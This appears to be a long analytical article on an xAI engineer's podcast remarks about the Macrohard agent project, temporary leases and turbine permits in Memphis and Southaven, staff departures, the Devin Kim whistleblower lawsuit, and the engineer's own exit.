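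A colleague, introduced as John, said the team was building strong reasoning models that work by typing commands, and that staff already used them every day. He said the next step was programs with windows and buttons, which he thought made up 80 to 95 per cent of the world's software. He put more emphasis on large-scale computing and reasoning than Ghori had. The team may have changed its approach in the weeks between the two accounts, or it may have been pursuing both approaches all along, with a small model to operate the screen and a larger one to plan.

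The new structure didn't last. Pohlen left and the reported pause began by mid-March, about a month after Musk told staff how important Macrohard would be.

The project reappeared in May, when SpaceX filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. In passages that Electrek quoted, SpaceX said it was developing Macrohard "together with Tesla" as a platform for "fully emulating digital workflows and augmenting human operation of computers". It added that the collaboration was in the "very early stages" and that the two companies had not settled the financial terms, who would own the intellectual property or how long they would work together.

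"Very early stages" is an odd description of a project that had filled a war room for four months and supplied virtual employees to its own company. The phrase may reflect legal caution, since investors can sue over exaggerated claims in a prospectus, or it may refer mainly to the arrangement with Tesla. It would also fit a project that had stopped in March and started again with a new partner. Tesla controls the software in its cars, so xAI could not have used them without Tesla's cooperation. According to the filing, the two companies still had no financial terms for Macrohard four months after the interview, so the plan to pay owners can hardly have been more than an idea in January.

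The filing kept one part of that idea, the use of cheap Tesla chips. SpaceX expected Macrohard to run on leading processors and on "cost efficient, next-generation Tesla processors". The passages Electrek quoted don't mention parked cars, and the Tesla chips could just as well go into a data centre. If "next-generation" means chips later than Hardware 4, the cars Ghori was counting don't have them.

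On 11 August 2026, the company, now called SpaceXAI, released a product close to what Ghori had described. It was an early test version of Grok Bot, an AI agent developed with Cursor, according to 龙's article *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Users message a bot as they would a colleague. The bot logs in to the tools they already have, including those without an API, and notifies them when it has finished or needs approval. Several bots can share a job, with a chief bot assigning work to others that specialise in email, expenses, hiring or software faults.

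SpaceXAI had tried the bots on its own staff first. Sales bots looked for customers overnight and left draft emails for people to approve in the morning, finance bots pulled receipts out of Gmail and filed expense reports, and others checked invoices and helped new employees get started. These examples of useful work come from the company's own website, but they are more specific than anything Ghori is quoted as saying about the virtual employees. Musk said testing would expand once the company fixed some basic problems.

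The article doesn't connect Grok Bot with Macrohard, and the partner was Cursor, not Tesla, so Grok Bot may have come from a different team. But judged by what it does, it carried out Ghori's central plan for an agent that works through a customer's existing programs and that the company tests on itself before selling. The way the agent adapts to a customer seems to have changed. Ghori's team studied footage of workers to find the steps they had left out, whereas Grok Bot is supposed to learn a user's habits over time.

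The bots run on computers in the cloud. SpaceXAI is not known to have paid any Tesla owner for computing time or to have reached a million emulators. It has not published a comparison that would test Ghori's figure of eight times human speed. It is unclear whether Macrohard continued as a separate project with Tesla after the May filing or was replaced by products like Grok Bot.

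## The carnival permit claim and the public record

Ghori's most repeated remark concerns the land under xAI's data centres. The newsletter post *I think it’s like for like carnivals* has a transcript of the 49-second passage. "The lease for the land itself was actually technically temporary," Ghori said, and this was "the fastest way to get the permitting through". He assumed the arrangement would become permanent, but thought xAI had "a very short-term lease at the moment technically for all the data centers". He then described "basically a special exception" from local and state government for anyone who wants to "modify this ground temporarily", and said of its usual purpose, "I think it's like for like uh carnivals and stuff".

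Ghori hedged most of this. He said "I think" before mentioning both the short lease and the carnivals, and "I assume" before predicting that the lease would become permanent. He also said "technically" twice, as if the legal terms differed from what everybody expected to happen. He was more definite that the first lease was temporary and that this sped up the permits, but xAI had arranged that lease about a year before he joined.

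Morse laughed and asked whether xAI was "actually just a carnival company", according to Briefly's extract, and Ghori played along. The phrase "carnival permit" was the press's shorthand, and neither of them used it in these exchanges. IBTimes UK went further and wrote of "cutting corners".

The remark combines a claim about a lease with a claim about a government exception. A lease is a contract with the landowner, and a short one doesn't normally excuse the tenant from needing permits. But if a local rule allows an unusual use of land for a few months, a short lease would help show that the use is temporary.

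### Leases and purchases

Ghori was right that xAI leased its first site. The property company Phoenix Investors bought the former Electrolux appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis in late 2023, along with 580 acres of spare industrial land. It had leased the property to xAI "by March", according to Phoenix Investors' *Home to One of the World's Largest Supercomputers*, an article from the property-data firm CoStar. That must mean March 2024, because xAI has occupied the building since June 2024, according to Peters in *Musk's rocket firm buys flagship Memphis data center for AI projects*.

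Neither Phoenix nor xAI seems to have published the length of the lease, so "very short-term" remains unconfirmed. Filling a building with processors would be risky if the landlord could take the building back within months. A short first term with a right to renew or buy would remove most of that risk and fit Ghori's description of a lease that was only "technically" temporary. Local officials didn't treat xAI as a temporary tenant. The head of the area's development board called the project the largest investment a newcomer had ever made in Memphis.

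The arrangement became permanent. An affiliate of Phoenix Investors (2026) announced on 23 May that it had sold the building and 217 acres to a SpaceX subsidiary for $185 million, four months after Ghori predicted a similar outcome.

xAI also leased land without a data centre on it. In October 2024 it won approval to lease 552 acres in southwest Memphis through an affiliate called CTC Property LLC, as Surrett (2024), in *XAI approved to lease 552 acres in Southwest Memphis for expansion*, reported. Ghori spoke of "the land itself" and of modifying "ground", so he may have been thinking of open land like this and not of the factory.

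His phrase "all the data centers" is harder to support, because xAI was buying property as well as leasing it. In July 2025 it paid $10 million for a former Duke Energy site near Memphis, according to CoStar News' *Supercomputer project led by Musk expands Memphis property holdings* (2025). According to ARY News' *Musk's xAI buys third building to expand AI compute power*, Musk later wrote that xAI had bought a third building, The Information used property records to place it outside Memphis, and xAI planned to begin converting it in 2026. Ghori may not have counted either purchase, because xAI bought the Duke Energy site for a power plant and the third building was a warehouse that was not yet a data centre. Still, the purchases show that xAI did not hold all its property on short leases.

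Later records look like those of any large developer. In March 2026, xAI filed for a $659 million building permit for a new 312,000-square-foot facility on Tulane Road in Memphis (Oladimeji, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI to Spend $659M on New Memphis Data Center Facility*). That July, it bought another ten acres in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, for a campus that by then included three data centres (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI buys 10 acres in Southaven*).

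The special exception is the least certain part of the claim. Many American cities issue temporary-use permits for carnivals, fairs and Christmas-tree stalls, which allow land to be used for a few weeks in ways its zoning would otherwise forbid. But the first Colossus building was already zoned for industry, and ProPublica reported that residents therefore couldn't use zoning to keep the supercomputer out, as people elsewhere had done. xAI probably wouldn't have needed a carnival exception to put computers in that building, though it might have needed one for something outside, such as equipment on open ground.

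No known published record confirms or refutes that xAI used a temporary land-use exception at any of its sites. The lack of a record is only weak evidence against Ghori, because a minor permit could remain in a local planning file for years without a reporter requesting it. Neither xAI nor local officials seem to have responded to the remark.

### The exemption for gas turbines in Memphis

xAI did rely on a temporary exemption that is well documented, but it concerned air pollution and not land. The company powered Colossus partly with gas turbines, which burn natural gas to drive a generator. Operators of large turbines usually need an air permit before they install them, and getting one can take many months.

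In August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, confirmed that xAI's turbines had none. Hardiman (2024) explained in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* that the machines weren't meant to be permanent and that xAI could soon draw its power from the public grid. Officials held that temporary turbines could run without a permit for up to 364 days. The Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported that more than 30 ran on that basis.

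The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, rejected that view. It counted at least 35 turbines at Colossus and said that xAI had never obtained the permits it needed to build or run them. *I think it's like for like carnivals* reproduces a statement in which the centre said that the turbines give off formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, in an area that already fails the federal smog standard. The statement also said that the cancer risk in Boxtown, the nearest neighbourhood, is four times the national average. That figure reflects decades of pollution from a steel mill, an oil refinery and other plants, so it helps explain why residents were worried about more pollution but doesn't measure the harm the turbines did.

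On 2 July 2025 the Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The Tri-State Defender reported that these would have selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. The civil rights organisation NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green appealed. The county's air pollution board upheld the permit six to one on 15 December, after a seven-hour hearing and a month before Ghori's interview came out. The permit allowed xAI to run those 15 turbines from then on, but didn't settle whether the company had needed a permit for the earlier turbines.

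In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a national rule setting emission standards for gas turbines. The rule didn't decide any case against xAI, though some headlines presented it as a finding that the company had acted illegally. xAI's opponents still took it as support for their view that a turbine needs an air permit even if it sits on a trailer.

### Southaven and the NAACP's lawsuit

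The same argument arose in Mississippi when xAI built Colossus 2. The data centre is in Memphis, but its turbines are in Southaven, on the former Duke Energy site. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* called this response to the opposition in Tennessee a "genius move".

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it could run turbines there without an air permit for up to 12 months while it planned a permanent plant (Hardiman, 2025, *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis*). The regulator considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

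The NAACP sued in April 2026 over the 27 turbines it knew of at the time. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) put their combined output at 495 megawatts or more and reported that the NAACP wanted pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each turbine as one violation and imposed the maximum, xAI would owe about $3.4 million for every day all 27 ran, though courts can set much lower penalties. After xAI added more turbines, the NAACP also asked for an emergency order to stop the pollution, as its lawyers announced in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. No ruling on that request is known.

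In June xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The government claimed the right to end a private group's lawsuit under the Clean Air Act. xAI supported the government in the appeals court by arguing that the US military was using Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict.

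Neither argument has stopped the case. The appeals court declined to pause it, and on 19 October the district court ruled that the government couldn't dismiss it on its own, as Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) reported. Four days later the Justice Department tried again with a formal claim against the NAACP, described in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case.

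The judge found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She also found, as Stan noted, that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but she held that this didn't bind the court. The ruling allows the case to continue and doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) pointed out. It applies to the Southaven turbines and not to those in Memphis, which ran under a different state's rules. But it makes it harder for xAI to argue that the turbines were exempt because they were on trailers and ran for a limited time.

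### Whether Ghori confused the two

Ghori may have confused the lease with the turbine exemption. This is conjecture, since he isn't known to have explained the remark, but both were officially temporary, let xAI start before a slower process had finished, and led to something permanent. He also mentioned an exception from "local and state government", which fits the turbines well because a county agency exempted them in Memphis and a state agency did so in Southaven. The carnival comparison fits them too, since fairground equipment is temporary, arrives on trailers and runs on its own generators.

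Ghori could easily have picked up this mix of details at work. Colleagues who had been through the first build might have told him about a short lease and a temporary exemption in the same conversation, and one might have made the carnival comparison as a joke. A few months later, he would have remembered only that something was temporary and had to do with carnivals.

His wording counts against this. He spoke of a lease and of modifying ground, and never mentioned turbines or air permits in the passage. An engineer who knew about the turbines would probably not call them land. He may also have been right, and xAI may have used a minor land-use exception that nobody has reported. The turbine exemption makes his story more believable because it shows that xAI was willing to build under temporary permissions, but it doesn't show that this particular permission existed.

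### The 122 days

Ghori ended the passage with the figure of 122 days, which xAI had used publicly since before he joined. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its stock-market filing, repeats it as the time the company took to finish the "first cluster" of Colossus in "the shell of an existing factory". The 122 days therefore cover only the first group of processors, not the whole site, and exclude the years someone else spent putting up the building.

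SpaceX gave no start or end date there for the 122 days. Musk announced at the start of September 2024 that the cluster had just come online, and counting back from then gives the beginning of May. That is after Phoenix had leased the factory to xAI and about a month before the date Peters gives for xAI moving in. The count may have started with the first work on the building or with an internal decision to go ahead, but it can't have started with the lease, because the total would then be at least 150 days.

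SpaceX compared the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. That would make xAI six times as fast, but the benchmark is for building on bare land, and xAI started with walls, a roof and industrial zoning. SpaceX didn't offer the fairer comparison with another company fitting out an empty factory.

The build time for Colossus 2 depends just as much on the choice of start and finish. SpaceX said it brought the first cluster there online in 91 days, while SemiAnalysis credited xAI with building in six months what had taken OpenAI and its partners 15. Both figures are unusually fast, and they could both be right if SpaceX stopped counting when the first processors switched on and SemiAnalysis counted until much more of the site was ready.

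The turbines probably explain more of that speed than any land arrangement. The factory was available and correctly zoned, but a data centre can't run without electricity, and xAI didn't have to wait for a full grid connection or an air permit. Ghori credited the lease in this passage, so even if he was right about its terms, he may have overestimated how much time it saved.

### The mobile generators

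Ghori reportedly also said that xAI had about 80 mobile generators. That number isn't in the transcribed carnival passage, and no direct quotation of it is known, so it is less reliable than the 122-day figure.

The general idea is sound. SpaceX wrote in its June 2026 filing that Colossus buys power from the grid when it is available and uses its own generation and batteries when the supply is cut back. Mobile generators would work well for providing that backup power.

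The figure of 80 is harder to match. The law centre's count of 35 turbines at Colossus and the NAACP's 27 in Southaven add up to 62. The total in January 2026 may have been lower, because the 364 days had run out in Memphis and xAI could have removed some of the turbines there. Eighty would be possible if the figure included diesel generators, or if it covered every machine xAI had ever brought in and not just those running at the time.

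## What other staff, Musk and court filings say about working at xAI

Other people who worked at xAI largely confirm Ghori's account of how fast and hard its staff worked. They are less impressed than he was by the results, and by August 2026 Musk was reportedly telling employees that xAI had fallen behind.

Few of these people are neutral. Ghori was recruiting when he gave his interview, while most of the critics had left, were suing or competing with xAI, or would speak to reporters only anonymously. Many of them also described the company after SpaceX had bought it. The closest match to Ghori is Devin Kim, who had the same job title and worked there from April 2024 to September 2025, overlapping with Ghori for about six months. Kim is now suing xAI, and his version of events comes mainly from the complaint his lawyers filed in June, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI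 and SpaceX* (2026).

### Speed

A former employee quoted in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* agreed with Ghori that staff were "iterating really fast", but felt the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and made nothing fundamentally different from its competitors' products. The article doesn't name this person, who left early in 2026 and feared retaliation, so it is hard to judge how much of the company they could see.

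Musk told staff on 11 February, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). That is true only in the long run. A company that is a year behind its rival and works 50 per cent faster needs two years to catch up. xAI started eight years after OpenAI, so its engineers could have been as fast as Ghori said and still have been behind.

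Trying to match Anthropic's latest releases may have made it harder for xAI to catch up. Teams treated each major Anthropic update as the standard to match and named some internal chat channels after Claude, according to *Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026), a Moroccan news site's summary of a July 2026 Bloomberg report on disorder at the company. By the time a rival releases a model, its engineers are already working on the next one, so a team that always aims at the latest release can stay just as far behind even if it puts out new versions every day, as Ghori said xAI did.

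At a meeting in mid-August, Musk reportedly told the staff of Cursor, the coding-tool company that SpaceX had just bought, that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets while xAI had "fallen behind". *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays this account from The Information, which based it on five anonymous insiders. Musk had some reason to exaggerate, since he wanted his new employees to feel needed, but he had also criticised xAI in public five months earlier.

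### Reliance on AI for coding

The best support for Ghori's claim that xAI's engineers relied heavily on AI is co-founder Tony Wu's 7 January message telling staff they had lost access to Anthropic's models. In extracts published by IBTimes UK, Wu warned of "a hit on productivity" and wrote that "AI is now a critical technology for our own productivity". He was writing to colleagues, not to the public or job applicants, and had nothing to gain by praising a competitor's product.

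The message also suggests that Grok could not fully replace Claude for this work, since otherwise losing Claude would have mattered little. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) similarly reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and that certain people at xAI were using alternatives such as Claude. It isn't clear how they could do so three months after the cut-off. They may have found another way to reach the models, or Bloomberg's sources may have been describing an earlier period. Pearl later retold this as though xAI's own staff didn't use Grok for coding at all, but Bloomberg referred only to "certain staffers".

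None of this contradicts Ghori's story of the 20 agents, but they may have owed some of their success to a competitor.

### Working hours

Kim's lawyers write that he "literally lived in the office" for his first four months, from April to August 2024. That goes well beyond the beds for surge nights that Ghori described. The lawyers present it as a sign of his commitment, not a grievance. xAI was building the first part of Colossus at the time, so those months may have been unusually demanding even for xAI.

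OpenAI (2025) was harsher in a court filing, attributing departures from xAI to Musk's management style, doubts about the company's prospects and an "unforgiving, unmanageable work schedule", among other reasons. xAI was suing OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal trade secrets, so OpenAI needed another explanation for why they had left. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She found that xAI hadn't alleged enough to show misconduct by OpenAI. She didn't have to decide why anyone had quit, so the remark about the work schedule remains one side's argument.

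Employees described burnout and damaged morale to the Financial Times in March 2026, according to Particle News' summary, *Musk begins xAI rebuild after founder exodus and coding shortfalls*. They and Ghori agree that the work was intense but disagree about whether people could stand it. Ghori was badly placed to judge that after ten months there.

### The departures of February and March 2026

On 2 February, engineers at xAI's Palo Alto headquarters cheered when Musk announced in a memo that SpaceX would buy the company. Some changed their profile pictures to show themselves as astronauts, according to *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*. Wu left a week later. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his exit the next day. At least six other researchers left within a few weeks, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *X-odus*.

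Two more co-founders, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, left in the second week of March. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), Zhang had overseen image generation, and Haotian Liu, who worked closely with him, also left.

Musk presented the February exits as part of a reorganisation that had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He told staff that some employees suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. That probably explains some of the exits, since the Financial Times reported that managers from SpaceX and Tesla had audited xAI and dismissed people over weak results. But Musk was also preparing a stock-market listing, and investors would find a planned reorganisation more reassuring than a loss of senior researchers.

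The people who left gave few reasons in public. Ba thanked Musk and promised to "stay close as a friend of the team". Such polite farewells are normal and are weak evidence of whether someone was happy. The Verge's anonymous source said many colleagues were disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content in Grok and its disregard for safety. Nolan also mentioned reports of tension over technical demands and the pace of product development.

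On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk wrote on X that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation in February that the company had outgrown some of its first employees, which wouldn't require new foundations. The statement also reflected poorly on Musk, who had run xAI from the start, although he softened it by saying that Tesla had once been through something similar.

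He didn't say what had been built wrong. He could have meant the software, the staff, how the teams were organised or the choice of products, so the statement doesn't refute any single remark of Ghori's. But it came only two months after Ghori's interview, which presented the company's methods as a reason for its success, and it is hard to read as anything but a lower opinion of the company.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* that Musk had apologised to the "many talented people" who were refused an offer or even an interview, and had said that he and a colleague were going back through old applications. Ghori had praised the way xAI chose its engineers. Both men could be right, because a company can interview well and still overlook good applicants it never interviews.

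### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026, alleging mainly that xAI fired him for warning that Grok was unsafe. No court is known to have ruled on his claims, and the following account is Kim's.

Kim says he chose xAI partly because Musk had warned for years about the dangers of AI. He asked to speak to Zhang and to the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, before accepting the job. From December 2024 he reported to Ba. Kim says Ba had already told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" and wanted to reach superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as fast as possible. That month Kim complained that the company was giving safety too few resources. In January and July 2025 he warned that Grok might help users make bombs or biological weapons, and he proposed stricter tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions.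 He alleges that Ba responded to concerns like these by saying that "AI safety is useless".

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed faulty code, but Kim blames clumsy instructions that the company had given the model to counter what it saw as political bias. He moved to the safety team full-time and, working with Hendrycks, concluded that the latest Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups. In August he sent a written report to the legal department, with a copy to Ba.

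Kim briefed Musk on the project on Friday 12 September and planned to present it to the company's leaders the following week. Kim alleges that on Monday evening Ba took him to an interview room, told him the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim called Hendrycks, who objected, but Ba made Kim hang up. An HR employee took Kim's laptop and walked him out. Kim wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back and says he got no reply.

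Kim has his own interests in the case. He is seeking damages and says xAI fired him partly to stop him from receiving shares he had been promised. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, when the case would attract the most attention. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had named him its president the week before. Hendrycks, his most important witness, co-founded the center.

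Much of Kim's story should be easy to check, though. If the August report and the message to Musk exist, the lawyers can produce them, and Hendrycks can testify about the call. The Verge's source lends some support to Kim's general point, and can't be Kim himself, who had left the year before. Ba's motive is harder to establish. Kim has to show that his complaints led to the dismissal, and xAI could answer that his work had disappointed his manager.

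Kim's main claim rests on a California law that protects employees who report what they have "reasonable cause to believe" is illegal, so the court could find for him without deciding whether Grok can help someone build a weapon.

xAI and SpaceX didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, and neither is known to have answered the allegations in public since. Kim repeated them at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October 2026. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government-relations manager at SpaceX, told the council that she didn't know about the firing. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, later told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. Menin's suspicion isn't evidence about the dismissal, and "I do not know" is neither a denial nor an admission.

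If Kim is right, xAI did not always welcome people who pushed back. Ghori said interviewers looked for candidates who objected to wrong requirements, and that Musk wanted disagreements settled by experiment. Kim says he objected, gathered evidence, and lost his job just before he could present it. A company in a hurry could easily welcome an engineer who says a feature needs less code, because that helps the team finish sooner, but not one who asks for more tests before a release, because that slows the team down.

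### Layers of management

Kim's career supports much of what Ghori said about freedom and responsibility. In his first months he built Starfleet Academy, a platform for collecting training data and testing models, which became the basis of a department. Within eight months he was leading a team. Until June 2026, Diego Pasini, whom Bloomberg described as college-aged, ran the department that supplies Grok with human-made training data.

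The same sources show that Ghori's description of three layers was a simplification. When Kim joined, xAI had about 30 employees and he reported directly to Musk. By December 2024, before Ghori arrived, Kim was supervising people himself and reporting to Ba. His staff therefore had Kim, Ba and Musk above them, which made four layers in all. Ghori may have counted team leaders as engineers because they still wrote code.

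His remark that "everyone's an engineer" also leaves out a large part of the workforce. According to Kim's lawyers, thousands of people used Starfleet Academy to collect training data. They included AI tutors, who review a model's answers and give it feedback. Ghori was describing the engineers around him, and he said little about what xAI was like for anyone else.

Ghori said admiringly that Musk went "fire to fire". Current and former employees quoted in *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup* complained of a constant "fire drill", in which projects shifted quickly and the roles of other leaders narrowed. Despite the difference in tone, they were plausibly describing the same habit. When Musk picks a team's problem, that team gets a decision within hours, but other teams may have to drop what they were doing. A team that needs two days to get started on a new task would lose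 a fifth of its time if its priorities changed every ten working days.

Short chains of command have a similar drawback. With few managers, an engineer can get approval in one conversation, but managers also keep teams from duplicating or undoing each other's work. Ten teams form 45 pairs, any of which might need to agree on something, and few managers are there to notice when they don't. Each team can then work quickly, as Ghori found, while the company keeps changing direction.

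A single manager can also block information. Kim alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. Kim says that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required by European rules, until Musk stepped in. According to Kim, Musk also told him that he had asked Ba to name one rubric, or scoring guide, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and Ba couldn't. This fits Ghori's description of Musk as a chief executive who checks small details, but it also suggests that Musk could go a long time without knowing what was happening one level below him.

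Musk later brought in managers he already trusted. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service Starlink, replaced Pasini in June 2026. By July, according to Elmarhar, Musk was relying on Starlink executives to steady the company. He evidently thought xAI needed more experienced leaders than it had when Ghori praised its lack of management layers.

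### Long-range planning

Ghori's claim that Musk sees bottlenecks years ahead has the least support from other staff. The speed of the Memphis build is some evidence for it, but only for buildings, power and processors. xAI's product work has been closer to improvisation. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, wrote that xAI's chatbot "companions" attracted less use than Musk expected and left him frustrated. Macrohard went from a top priority to a reported pause in about a month.

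Coding is the clearest case. xAI's own engineers depended on AI coding tools by January 2026, so the company was well placed to see how valuable such tools would become. Musk made coding one of four main areas in February and acknowledged in March that Grok was behind its rivals at coding. xAI then hired two senior people from Cursor. In April, SpaceX agreed to a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy it, and it completed the purchase in August for $60 billion. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November. Cursor's business may have grown enough to justify the difference, but a company that had foreseen the need years earlier would probably have built its own product or bought one for less.

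Working back from a revenue target may suit hardware better than software, because xAI's own plans mostly determine what a data centre needs. Demand for its coding tool depends on what Anthropic and OpenAI release in the meantime, which Musk could not control.

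## The departure and the possible reasons for it

Ghori announced his departure on X on 19 January 2026, writing, "I have left xAI. Nothing but love to my former team and coworkers!" He also changed his X profile to "MACROHARD @xAI prev" ("prev" meaning "previously"). According to *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights*, the post got thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but nobody at xAI commented publicly.

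Ghori's words "I have left" don't establish whether he resigned or was dismissed. They sound like a resignation, but people often write the same thing after being dismissed, because it is true and avoids an argument. His warmth towards his colleagues is no more informative, since he thanked his team and not Musk or the company.

No later explanation from Ghori, Morse, xAI or Musk is known, nor is any new job or company of Ghori's. In January his profile still mentioned Emergent Ventures, which had given him a grant, and called him "Conqueror of the Seven Seas".

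Ghori's silence is weak evidence that he was dismissed. If he had resigned for reasons unrelated to the podcast, he could have ended the rumours with one more sentence. But he may have signed an agreement not to discuss his exit, or he may not have minded the attention. xAI's silence is less informative, because companies rarely explain why an employee left.

Bloomberg, the Financial Times and The Information published a good deal of inside information about xAI during 2026, but none of them is known to have reported why Ghori left. The Information wrote only that he left shortly after the podcast came out.

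### The four days

If a typical xAI engineer stays for two years, the chance of leaving in any particular four-day period is about 1 in 180, so an unrelated exit this soon after the interview would be quite a coincidence. But companies may also seldom fire people over interviews, so the timing alone doesn't make a dismissal likely. If one in 20 interviews of this kind led to a dismissal within four days, a dismissal would be about nine times as likely as a coincidence. If only one in 500 did, a coincidence would be nearly three times as likely as a dismissal. Nobody outside xAI knows which rate is closer to the truth.

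People also notice the timing of an interview only when the guest leaves soon after it. If employees of technology companies gave 180 long interviews a year, about one of them would leave within four days for unrelated reasons, and few people would think about the other 179. This applies less to Ghori than to an obscure guest, because clips of his interview were already spreading before he left.

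A decision to leave could also have led to the interview. An engineer who has decided to leave has less to lose by speaking openly, and might accept an invitation he would otherwise turn down. The recording date would help test this, but Morse doesn't seem to have published it. Podcasts often come out days or weeks after recording, so Ghori may have spoken well before the four days began.

The episode came out on a Thursday, and Ghori posted on the following Monday, a public holiday in the United States, so only one ordinary working day fell in between. A dismissal over the interview would have had to be quick, which is plausible at a company where everything was due "yesterday". An ordinary resignation fits the dates less well. American employees customarily give two weeks' notice, so Ghori would have resigned around 5 January. But *Engineer at Elon Musk's xAI Departs After Spilling the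 Beans* reported that he was still encouraging people to join his team days before he left. He may have skipped the notice period, or xAI may have released him as soon as he resigned, as companies often do when a departing employee knows confidential plans.

### Dismissal over the interview

If xAI dismissed Ghori for disclosing company matters, something he said in the interview was probably new and unwelcome. Macrohard, the 122 days and the general idea of using idle Teslas were already public. The more likely disclosures are the target of a million emulators, the idea of paying Tesla owners, the virtual employees on the organisation chart and the rebuild that one engineer was doing with 20 agents. A competitor could have got some idea of xAI's plans from these details, although few competitors could copy a plan that depends on Tesla's cars. The unsigned article also mentioned a warning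 that Ghori's remarks could help someone attack xAI's infrastructure.

His remark about temporary leases was probably riskier for the company. xAI had spent more than a year defending its use of temporary exemptions for the Memphis turbines. Ghori was talking about land, but by calling a temporary arrangement "the fastest way to get the permitting through," he gave xAI's critics a useful quotation. xAI was also close to a sale to SpaceX, which became public two weeks after he left. Companies negotiating a deal usually want tight control over what their staff say.

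However, xAI gave no outward sign of treating the interview as a leak. The episode stayed on Morse's list. The company was suing OpenAI over trade secrets at the time, so it was willing to go to court, but it isn't known to have taken any action against Ghori. It also didn't dispute what he said, which IBTimes UK found unusual for a company that typically pushes back against critics. But I would not expect much more of a public reaction even if xAI had dismissed him.

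Millions of people had already seen clips, so taking the episode down would have achieved little. A denial or a lawsuit would have shown which remarks mattered.

Ghori could have been dismissed for speaking without approval even if he disclosed nothing damaging. Many companies make staff clear interviews with the communications department first, and a manager who enforces that rule strictly may not care how flattering the interview was. This would explain how he could have lost his job over an appearance that some viewers called "marketing gold" for recruiting. *xAI Engineer Fired for Podcasting?*, an episode of the San Francisco technology podcast Members of Technical Staff, raised this possibility alongside leaked secrets and a deliberate "grand exit".

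This explanation depends on whether xAI had such a rule and whether Ghori followed it, and neither is publicly known. If he had permission, a dismissal over the content would also be less likely, though still possible, because a press officer who approves an interview can't know everything the guest will say in 71 minutes.

### Benjamin De Kraker's resignation

Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's Human Data Team, said the company forced him out over a public post a month before Ghori joined. The February 2025 post ranked AI models by coding ability and put Grok 3, then unreleased, below OpenAI's model. According to Futurism's *Poster's Paradise*, xAI told him to delete the post or be fired. He refused, calling it a "harmless personal opinion", and resigned.

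De Kraker said xAI treated even the words "Grok 3 – TBD" as confidential, although Musk had announced the model on X more than a month earlier. Musk called the forced resignation "weird", according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign*. If Musk meant that he disagreed with it, other managers probably demanded the resignation without him, and they could have done the same to Ghori.

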